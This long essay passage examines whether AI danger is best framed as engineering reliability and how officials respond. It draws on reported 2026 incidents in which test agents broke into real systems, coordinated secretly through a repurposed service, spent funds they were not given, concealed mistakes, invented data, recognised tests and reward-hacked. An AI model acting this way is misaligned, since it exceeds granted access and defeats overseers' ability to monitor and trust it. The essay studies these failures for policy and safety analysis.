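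Finally, officials resist an argument that limits their authority. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any other role in operations, but a general would find even the role of granting exceptions hard to accept. Hegseth's reaction differs from solution aversion because he granted that the concern was understandable but still rejected the remedy.

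All of these conditions were present in the Anthropic dispute, so it can't show which mattered most. The three cases also come from one department under one secretary, and another secretary might have responded differently. The same administration has supported research on making AI more robust, which helps it use AI sooner.

Some people with long military experience sided with Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta. They no longer had deadlines to meet or authority to lose. But the case was about the limits of the Pentagon's legal powers, so their support doesn't show that they shared Amodei's view of what Claude could safely do.

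## How accurately the framing describes AI failures

Officials can accept or reject a description of a danger whether or not it is accurate, so the Pentagon's refusal doesn't show that Amodei was wrong about autonomous weapons. The accuracy of the engineering-reliability framing depends partly on whether AI systems meet the conditions under which reliability methods work.

To measure reliability, an engineer needs a specified function, a list of the ways the system can fail, and tests that resemble real use. A refinery pump meets these requirements fairly well. It has to move a specified volume of liquid at a specified pressure, engineers have recorded for decades how its seals and bearings wear out, and a test rig can reproduce the conditions in the plant.

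A general-purpose AI agent fits the engineering-reliability framing poorly. Its function is roughly to do what its user and developer would approve of, which nobody can write down in full. Developers also keep finding failures that nobody had listed. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, and found that these conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of its written rules for the model. Realistic trials are also hard to arrange because people keep changing what they use AI for. OpenAI has warned that a collection of older public conversations may not trigger the failures that occur in current use.

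### What 3,000 clean trials show

The 3/n rule gives some support to Hegseth's plan to find faults through use. If a system fails independently with probability p on each use, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such trials, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

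After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. That may be acceptable for a program that drafts letters, but not for one that controls power stations.

Each hypothetical agent in this table could pass 3,000 trials without a failure, and its testers would then report a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent. Even that figure is too optimistic if the assumptions are false.

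| Problem | How the agent behaves | True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use differs from testing | It breaks rules on a fifth of impossible tasks and never otherwise. Impossible tasks are 1% of real use, but the tests include none | 0.2% | 100% |
| Failures share a cause | It always fails on 5% of task types. The testers ran 30 types, 100 times each | 5% | 21% |
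| The agent recognises tests | It breaks rules in 1% of real uses, and in 1% of the tests it takes for real use. It recognises 95% of tests | 1% | 22% |

Testers can include impossible tasks once they know these matter. They can also count task types instead of runs, so that 30 types give a weaker but correct bound of about 10 percent. Running more of the same tests helps much less if the agent recognises them. If the agent in the last row recognised 99 percent of tests, its chance of a clean record would rise to 74 percent, and if it recognised all of them, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

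A shared cause also affects when failures happen. A thousand failures in a million uses could be spread over a year, or they could all happen in one afternoon because every copy of a model has the same flaw. Society can cope with the spread-out failures much more easily.

### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents resembled an ordinary accident report. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The obvious remedy is to check the connection before each test.

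A month later, Anthropic also found fault with the models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admitted that it had relied largely on a "single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, but it also described two alignment problems. The models initially believed that their surroundings were simulated, and they may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that preserved this belief. They were also willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The test itself contributed, since the instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

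A British case is harder to blame on a bad connection. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so no barrier had failed.

Anthropic also had trouble counting its failures. It searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July but missed a group of them. It later found a fourth incident in that group, dating from January.

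OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in the company's own cybersecurity tests got around working controls that kept them off the internet. In July they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. They also exchanged messages and divided up work, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

Much of OpenAI's explanation could have come from a report on a factory accident:

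- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.
- OpenAI had not extended the safeguards on its public products to these tests. Its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
- One team had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was.

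OpenAI later found that the agents' tendency to compromise systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. This supports the reliability engineer's view that a failure rate means little without the conditions of use. It also shows that a test that leaves out protections customers would have can make a product look more dangerous than it is.

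The agents' written reasoning fits the engineering account less well, because a faulty mechanical part does not consider whether its actions are right. One agent paused because it reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI used both framings, blaming gaps in its safeguards while calling the incident a "warning shot" about possible loss of control.

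By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most occurred in May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the six cases OpenAI published in September included attempts to conceal mistakes and invent data.

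Invented data looks like an ordinary quality problem, and a developer can reduce it by checking outputs. Concealment makes those checks less reliable, because testers may conclude that an agent has improved when it has only become better at hiding its mistakes.

Officials' response to the breach of an Australian government website fit the accident framing better than any other part of the case. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. His complaint was about how long OpenAI took to reveal the breach, according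 to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the Australian government.

A prime minister can demand faster notice of a breach, as some state incident-reporting laws already do, without knowing why the agent broke in. But preventing another breach requires finding out whether the agent misunderstood the limits of its task or understood and ignored them.

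Nobody outside the companies can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because that requires a full count of failures and a count of uses. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI did not disclose the incident and later explained that it was similar to ones the company had already shared. A reliability engineer would want to know about it because of that similarity, since a repeated failure is better evidence of the failure rate than a single one. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* found that public information about an incident was often too limited to grade it easily.

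### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers and sociologists who study accidents have long known that looking for a broken part can miss the cause. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), drawing on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

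Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems with two features. Their parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and they are tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Adding safety devices doesn't always help, because each one creates further interactions.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software had both done what their designers specified.

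In Leveson's method, an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits. These controls include managers, regulators and legislators as well as valves and software. An investigator asks what each control was supposed to do and, for the people, what they knew and why their decisions seemed sensible at the time.

Treating AI danger as an engineering-reliability problem explains a lot about the Hugging Face incident. The agents had turned a shared service for installing software into a message board, an interaction nobody had planned. Their heavy use eventually crashed the service, and staff erased the messages when rebuilding it, without understanding what the messages meant. OpenAI restarted its tests, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. The company has since clarified which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. If responders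 can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false, they are now expected to pause the activity.

Supporters of the broader view can therefore answer some of the critics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that talk of accidents directs attention to the last step before the harm. A search for a faulty component does this, but an investigator using Leveson's method would ask why Uber's engineers felt they had to disable a brake.

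Studying accidents can also lead someone to recommend against building a technology. Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because their accidents were inevitable and potentially catastrophic. Arnold and Toner's brief for policymakers proposed nothing so drastic, so officials who learn about AI accidents from a brief like theirs get a milder version of the subject than Perrow's.

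The broader view is weaker on systems that search for gaps in their own controls. The operators at Three Mile Island were confused but wanted the reactor to stay safe, while OpenAI's agents were looking for a way past their controls. Leveson's method can treat such an agent as another decision-maker with its own goals, like a manager under pressure to cut costs. But an agent can try thousands of routes around a rule in a weekend, which no manager does, so an analyst who lists the unsafe interactions in advance is likely to miss some.

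### Whether "accident" excuses the developer

David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "accident" absolves the people who build and deploy AI, even though they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He considered "misuse" no more accurate, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He compared the problem to climate change and expected negligence to be normal unless governments regulate.

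Several readers replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which everyone calls accidents but people still blame on Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" did more to excuse companies, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes added that the official inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu noted that road safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody could have prevented what happened.

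Krueger called Shah's argument a good point, but answered that people who hear about accidents will conclude that developers should simply be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful. He also clarified that he mainly objected to dividing all AI risk into accidents and misuse, more than to either word.

The 2026 incidents support Krueger on foreseeability. Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016 how a system might cheat to earn its reward. OpenAI illustrates its own report with a well-known early example, a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle and keep collecting the same targets. Anthropic had described both of its models' alignment problems in earlier publications. "Accident" fits these cases in the aviation sense of a loss that nobody planned or wanted, but not in the sense of something nobody could have expected.

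Evidence from the companies also supports Krueger's point about incentives. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10 percent for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. That could be ordinary carelessness, and Anthropic was willing to slow down to fix it. But a company that repairs its own tests still faces pressure from its competitors. Anthropic also called for a way to coordinate the pace of the whole industry, and OpenAI wrote in September that the industry could not responsibly go on scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

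### When the system does what training rewarded

Another objection is that some of these systems did not malfunction. If the program that scores an agent's work during training doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the cheating. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as saying there was reason to believe this had happened with OpenAI's agents. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common and more elaborate during one training run, and that training had reinforced it.

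An agent trained in this way has learned to do what the training rewarded instead of what the developer intended. If the scoring program didn't detect the cheating, an agent that cheated successfully every time would get a perfect score on the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, even though greater reliability would make this agent more dangerous.

Engineers can answer that the developer specified the wrong thing. Arnold and Toner counted this as one of their three kinds of failure, so the accident framing can include it. But a correct specification has to cover everything the developer would object to, including things nobody has thought of. Someone who sees the break-ins as a malfunction may also look for the fault in the wrong place. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated entry in the incident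 monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes the models' malfunction to misconfigured test environments. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not why it was willing to break into them.

Anthropic tested one possible reason by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its enclosure, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

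This is better evidence than any single incident, because the researchers compared the model before and after the training. It suggests that an ordinary quality problem, faulty practice tasks, can produce the behaviour described by people worried about loss of control. On this evidence, the engineering framing is right about one cause and one remedy, and the loss-of-control framing is right about how the resulting system behaves. However, Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause, and the reassuring result for its public models came from simulations, which a model may recognise.

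### What researchers study as AI safety

The engineering framing describes most published research on AI safety better than it describes the worst incidents of 2026. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), the review Kasirzadeh drew on for Tech Policy Press, sorted 383 papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The most common of the eight kinds was noise and outliers, meaning data that is corrupted or unlike the rest. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that bypass their reward signals or resist correction.

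Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety work that engineers already do in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They worry that people who doubt predictions of extinction will resist safety measures if they think the field is only about extinction. Their review supports the claim that much of the field is ordinary engineering. But they searched for words such as "safe" and "robust", stopped before AI agents were common, and left out the online forums where people discuss loss of control most. The failures that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 belong partly to the category with the fewest papers in the review.

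*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that defining AI safety too narrowly has practical drawbacks. It examines the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, whose methods include identifying hazards, estimating their likelihood and recommending ways to reduce them. Plenty of technical work fits this definition, including research on agents that exploit badly designed rewards. But the definition leaves out both theoretical arguments that capable systems will tend to acquire resources and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

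Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer to count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, whatever its methods. Their definition includes both bias and extinction, which the two political sides of the debate often treat as rival concerns. They care about the definition because it affects which research gets funded and which experts governments consult. An official who thinks of AI danger as an engineering problem will probably consult an engineer, who could explain how an agent got out of its test environment but might have little to say about whether competing companies can agree to slow down.

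### A refinery's standard of risk

A reliability engineer can still reach an alarming conclusion. In December 2025, *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, compared AI development with the oil industry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the essay, but the views are the author's own.

Refineries rate each danger by its probability and its consequences, usually over a year. The engineer estimates that a well-run refinery will routinely accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from any one source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. For a danger to everyone, the engineer cites Arthur Compton, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, who had decided to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million.

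AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent for human extinction from AI, depending on how the question was worded. Even 5 percent is about 17,000 times Compton's limit of 3 in a million. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that a huge investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of ten. Starting from 5 percent, the most favourable combination would leave a risk of 50 in a million, still well above the limit.

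These figures are less solid than the ones a refinery uses. The engineer acknowledges that the comparison sets the total risk from a whole field against limits for single projects, and that it ignores the benefits of AI. More seriously, the 5 percent comes from a survey of opinion. A refinery's estimates come from years of equipment failure records, and no such record exists for superintelligence. The argument takes its limit on acceptable risk from reliability engineering but its estimate of the danger from the debate over loss of control.

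The engineer's distinction between evident and hidden failures doesn't depend on that estimate. Drivers notice a flat tyre at once, but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. Training a model to pass tests for deception may make it honest, or may make it deceive more skilfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously. When it added a monitor to its training environments in the summer of 2026, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

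In mature industries, engineers tell decision-makers how much risk remains after all precautions. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published such a figure. An official who took the reliability framing literally could ask for one and the evidence behind it.

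## Whether officials accept it because it is accurate or because it is comfortable

The engineering-reliability framing is partly accurate, and it is also undemanding, because an official who accepts it can order some tests, stay on good terms with the industry and never mention extinction. Officials may accept the framing because they have learned how AI systems fail, or they may just prefer this easier response.

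A convenient belief can still be true. A person selling a house hopes it has no dry rot, and it may well have none. But a buyer learns very little from the seller's confidence, because most sellers would sound confident either way. A surveyor's report is better evidence, because the surveyor would have written something different if the house were rotten.

### The debunking argument

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives its general form. Some process explains why a person holds a belief, that process does not track the truth, and so the person is not justified in holding the belief. The simplest case is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Applied to officials, the argument would run:

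1. Officials believe that AI danger is a reliability problem because the belief is comfortable.
2. Comfort would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So officials are not justified in believing it.

The first premise is hard to establish because nearly every belief has some irrelevant cause. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity. The argument works only if comfort explains the belief so fully that evidence played no part. A civil servant might first like audits because they protect officials from blame, then read OpenAI's incident reports and find good reasons for audits there. Those reasons would support the belief regardless of how it began.

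A successful debunking argument shows that a belief is unjustified, but the belief may still be true. Such arguments can also apply to both sides of a dispute. Officials have a motive to believe AI danger is manageable, and campaigners have a motive to believe it is enormous, because their donations and public attention may depend on it. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines the habit of dismissing people who disagree with us as biased. An advocate who says officials hold a view because it is comfortable should be ready to answer whether their own view is held for a similar reason.

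Suppose officials would accept a claim with probability a if it were true and b if it were false. Their acceptance is then evidence that multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a/b. The figures below are invented, and each row starts from a 50 percent chance that the claim is true.

| Kind of claim | Officials accept it if true | Officials accept it if false | Chance it is true, once they accept it |
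|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Judged on the evidence | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Uncomfortable | 20% | 5% | 80% |

Officials rarely accept an uncomfortable claim about AI, but when they do, it is good evidence that the claim seemed accurate to them. By this reasoning, a British parliamentarian's signature on a statement about extinction is stronger evidence than an official's support for testing. The difference shrinks if signing has no downside for the parliamentarian, or if they would have signed anyway because of the famous names on the statement.

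### Reassuring plans and ritual audits

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studies organisations that reassured the public about dangers they could not control, and he calls some of their plans "fantasy documents". The US Postal Service planned how to deliver mail after a nuclear war, including who would replace dead managers and what transport would remain. In the early 1980s, members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills. Oil companies promised to collect 10 million gallons of spilled oil from the sea. Other planners promised to evacuate crowded Long Island after a nuclear accident, although emergency workers might well have left their posts to look after their families.

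The planners made these promises believable by treating a rare disaster as a larger version of a common one. Guillén (2001), who reviewed the book for *Administrative Science Quarterly*, gives the example of electric utilities, which dealt with natural disasters all the time and used plans that had worked for those to prepare for reactor accidents. An AI company might similarly plan for a loss of control by adapting its procedure for an ordinary hack. That procedure assumes that staff can lock the intruder out and trust their own monitoring. Neither assumption would be safe if the intruder were the AI model that did the monitoring.

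Clarke thinks planning can help, and he describes disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm. Guillén's main criticism is that Clarke wavers over whether fantasy documents do nothing or make matters worse by lowering people's guard. Another group of researchers is more hopeful about organisations in general. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their view, that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". A plan that reassures people may therefore still be sound, and someone has to check whether its assumptions would hold in a disaster before dismissing it.

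In the 1990s, Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a related argument about audits. Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and schools. Auditors could not inspect all that work, so they increasingly checked whether an organisation had a system for checking itself. Power called this a ritual of verification, which could reassure people even if nobody had looked closely at the work. The outside auditors in the White House Accord could similarly approve a company's controls without testing a model themselves.

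Even Maltby, who disputes Power's thesis in *There is no such thing as audit society*, grants that it was extraordinarily successful. Power (2019) later presented a model, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, in which auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may strengthen them. For example, an auditor who asks for an AI agent's activity logs gives the company a reason to keep them. Investigators would then have those logs after a break-in, even if the auditor had barely read them.

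### Jetliners and reactors

The boldest reassurance is a claim to have measured the probability of a catastrophe in advance. Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) explains why tests alone cannot support such a claim. American regulators want each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion hours between failures. One test of that length would take over 114,000 years, and running many tests in parallel doesn't shorten it enough. Engineers therefore install duplicate parts. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and they fail independently, both will fail on 1 flight in 100 million.

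That result depends heavily on the parts failing independently. If 1 percent of each part's failures come from a cause that disables both, they will fail together about once in a million flights, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. Birds fly in flocks, so if one engine hits a bird, the other is more likely to hit one too.

The same arithmetic could mislead an official about AI. The accord has four layers of control, but the later ones mostly review the work of the first, so a deception that gets past the first could get past all four. If each layer missed one problem in ten, an official who multiplied the rates would conclude that only 1 in 10,000 got past them all, and could underestimate the risk.

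Jetliners are nevertheless about as reliable as the calculations predict. By one estimate that Downer cites, a traveller who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash. He argues that this is because the industry relies on its calculations much less than it says. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly nearly identical aircraft for enormous numbers of hours, and investigators trace failures to their causes. After two Comet jets were lost in the 1950s, designers learned that cracks formed at the corners of rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed.

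Concorde had an unusual design. Airlines flew only 14 of them, and one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights made Concorde roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary jets. Nuclear reactors are also few and varied, with about 400 running before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Estimates of the past rate of serious meltdowns range from one in 1,300 to one in 3,600 reactor-years, or one every three to nine years for 400 reactors.

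Engineers can learn from the heavy use of AI systems, as they do with jetliners, but AI designs change much faster, so less of that experience carries over to the next model.

The best reply to this scepticism also comes from aviation. In 1926, at the urging of an industry that wanted the public's trust, Congress told the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes. Over the following decades, such bureaucratic routines helped to cut deaths. Officials may therefore adopt a procedure because it is comfortable and still save lives. According to Downer, that depends on investigators finding out what went wrong and on designs staying similar enough for the lesson to apply to the next aircraft.

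### How strategists talked about nuclear war

A technical vocabulary can be comfortable too. In 1984 Carol Cohn attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons for college teachers, then spent a year among the civilian analysts who worked on American nuclear strategy. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), she reports that when she first asked questions in plain English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, but that they talked to her at length once she used phrases such as "escalation dominance".

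The new vocabulary limited what Cohn could say. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist, and the nearest acceptable term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons. The analysts also counted weapons instead of people in their calculations. One writer concluded that a country that struck first would end up worse off than its victim, because it would use two missiles to destroy each of the victim's. Cohn found herself becoming less frightened of nuclear war, and she could discuss the weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

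She argues that this language leads its speakers to compare "good nukes" with "bad nukes" and to forget the option of having none. Reliability language could affect officials similarly. With the AI agent that runs power stations, for example, they would ask whether the agent had passed its tests but might never ask whether an agent should have that job.

Cohn's evidence is her own experience of one professional community. The same vocabulary could also serve disarmament. In December 1987, a few months after her article appeared, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate a class of missiles. The negotiators could not have written it without technical terms for ranges, launchers and inspections. Cohn also found the language useful to learn.

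She doubted that it brought much influence, though, because she suspected strategists mostly used it to justify decisions officials had made for other reasons. If AI policy works the same way, an advocate who masters the language of assurance will get into more meetings but won't change many decisions.

### What each explanation predicts

Officials who accept the reliability framing because it is accurate are likely to respond to incidents, change their remedies as the danger changes, and accept burdensome remedies when the danger is large. Those who accept it because it is comfortable are likely to propose the same remedy whatever the danger, and to weaken it when somebody powerful objects.

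A response to an incident is weak evidence that officials think the description is accurate, because officials who only want to avoid blame also have to do something after a public failure. Their choice of action is better evidence, and so is anything they do before the public is paying attention.

Refusing a burdensome remedy doesn't prove that an official doubts the danger either, just as many people who smoke know that smoking causes cancer. Defense Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns about autonomous weapons understandable and still rejected the limits it wanted, so his refusal is better evidence of his priorities than of his beliefs.

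| What officials did | Which explanation it favours | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their testing institutes in 2025, after a change of government in Washington and with no AI accident to prompt it | Comfort | The British institute kept much the same work |
| California required developers to report some kinds of deception by AI models, before the break-ins of 2026 | Accuracy | Reporting costs developers little |
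| The Treasury called in the heads of large banks the day Anthropic announced its Mythos model | Accuracy | Protecting banks was already its job |
| The White House cut the early access it sought to new models from 90 days to at most 30 | Comfort | Thirty days may be enough to test hacking skill |
| Federal officials finished a test of how well models can hack, weeks after agents had hacked companies unasked | Comfort | They had an August deadline and had begun before the break-ins |
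| Twelve British MPs proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres | Accuracy | Backbenchers would not have to use the powers |
| Illinois required annual outside audits of large developers | Accuracy, weakly | Audits are familiar, and these start only in 2028 |

### The same remedy for different dangers

Over five years, American officials considered tests, audits or reports for very different problems, as one would expect if they accept the reliability description because it is comfortable. Colorado legislators required testing in 2021 because insurers' software might discriminate. In 2023 Senator Blumenthal suggested independent scorecards because chatbots gave wrong answers. The White House ordered a test in June 2026 because models could find security flaws in software, and in September it announced audits after agents broke out of their test environments.

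A defender of these officials could argue that testing is a sensible first response to many different problems, as a blood test is for many illnesses, provided officials look for the right thing and act on what they find. Officials did change some of what they were looking for. The accord covers a model's alignment as well as its capabilities, and the White House task force commissioned a study of "model control and accountability".

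Officials were much less willing to decide what should happen after a bad result. Neither the June order nor the September accord requires a company to hold back a model that fails. State laws are binding, but their penalties are modest. In New York, the fine for a first violation would be at most 0.2 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue.

Federal officials seem to have accepted that the danger was real because of events, but their response depended more on what was comfortable. The case that officials accepted the description because it was accurate is stronger for California's legislators, who acted before the worst incidents, and for the few British MPs who proposed a power that the industry would dislike. But none of them had to give up much themselves, so even their actions reveal little about whether they would have accepted an accurate description that was uncomfortable.

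### Explaining an incident away

Officials can also respond to an incident by deciding that it has no bearing on other systems. Governments and nuclear agencies had long promised that reactors like those at Fukushima were safe, but during the disaster workers borrowed flashlights from nearby homes to read the gauges, and the emergency plans did not mention cooling the reactor cores with seawater. Downer (2013) argues in *Disowning Fukushima* that the governments and agencies protected their credibility by describing the disaster in ways that separated it from their methods for assessing risk. For instance, nuclear experts stressed that reactors elsewhere had different designs.

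A difference in design can be a good reason to discount an accident. But Downer notes that if reactors are too different for one meltdown to count against the others, their years without a meltdown can't count in one another's favour either.

OpenAI's agents were running without the safeguards on the company's public products when they broke into Hugging Face, so an official may reasonably conclude that the incident is weak evidence about ChatGPT. That official should then give equally little weight to a model's good behavior in a test that differs from ordinary use.

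Officials have so far acknowledged the incidents of 2026. The accord's drafters included a clause against unintended hacking, and the Australian prime minister described a break-in by an OpenAI agent to the public. But he complained mainly about the late notification, which governments already know how to punish. Few governments have asked companies to show that their other models would not do the same.

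### Whether advocates should soften the message

If officials choose remedies partly for comfort, advocates can either make the danger sound familiar or say plainly what they fear. Lee Sharkey recommended the word "accident" in 2017 partly so that people in government would not have to bring up extinction themselves. Familiar language also helps advocates answer Representative Ted Lieu's question about which harm a law should prevent.

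Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, urged advocates in 2025 to be much blunter, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief, and treat the belief accordingly. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were "much bigger than that", and described superintelligence wiping people out, in a process that could start within three years.

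Soares also thinks a mild remedy can make a warning less believable. He asks why people who expected everyone to die would propose annual reports. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill should have been even weaker. Soares pointed instead to how national politicians talked about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance both discussed AI as an ordinary industry, with Cruz saying that regulation would put the United States behind China and Vance saying that it would protect established companies.

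Soares's summary understates the bill's requirements, since it would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models. He admits that the veto was consistent with his friend's view as well as his own.

Soares's argument is nearly the reverse of solution aversion, in which a demanding remedy makes people doubt the problem. Both effects could be real, since a listener might distrust a remedy that seems far too small for the danger as well as one that seems far too large. In an experiment with the power-station blackout, Soares would expect officials to find the story of an agent hiding its conduct more believable if the sender proposed a ban rather than incident reports.

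Soares's best evidence is the response to the book in which he and his co-author openly predict extinction. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is impressive for something so blunt, but the sample is tiny and Soares reported it while promoting the book. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so publicly. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements but pointed out that bluntness might still have failed in 2023.

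Soares hoped politicians, journalists and ordinary people would be taking the risk of extinction seriously by the end of 2025. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which introduces a March interview with him, describes the public as having moved on to using AI for work and birthday parties. A month later, after Anthropic disclosed what its Mythos model could do, members of Congress were asking experts about the danger. The disclosure probably influenced them more than anyone's choice of words.

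Some advocates can be candid without talking about extinction. Soares asks people to say what they believe, and some who use the language of accidents, such as Arnold and Toner, believe exactly what it conveys.

Softened language misleads officials when it leaves out something that would change their decision. Suppose an advocate privately fears that an AI agent running power stations would hide signs of strain, but asks the regulator only for tests in extreme heat, because the regulator is more likely to agree to those. The agent passes and the regulator approves it. The advocate has said nothing false, but a regulator who had heard about the fear might have demanded tests the agent could not recognise as tests, or refused to let it run the stations at all.

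An advocate can describe the danger bluntly and still propose a remedy officials recognise, as ControlAI did. This is easier for campaigners than for people inside government, because a campaigner who sounds strange may lose a meeting, while a junior civil servant may lose a superior's confidence. The civil servant can reduce that risk by quoting someone senior, as Lord Fairfax quoted the head of MI5.
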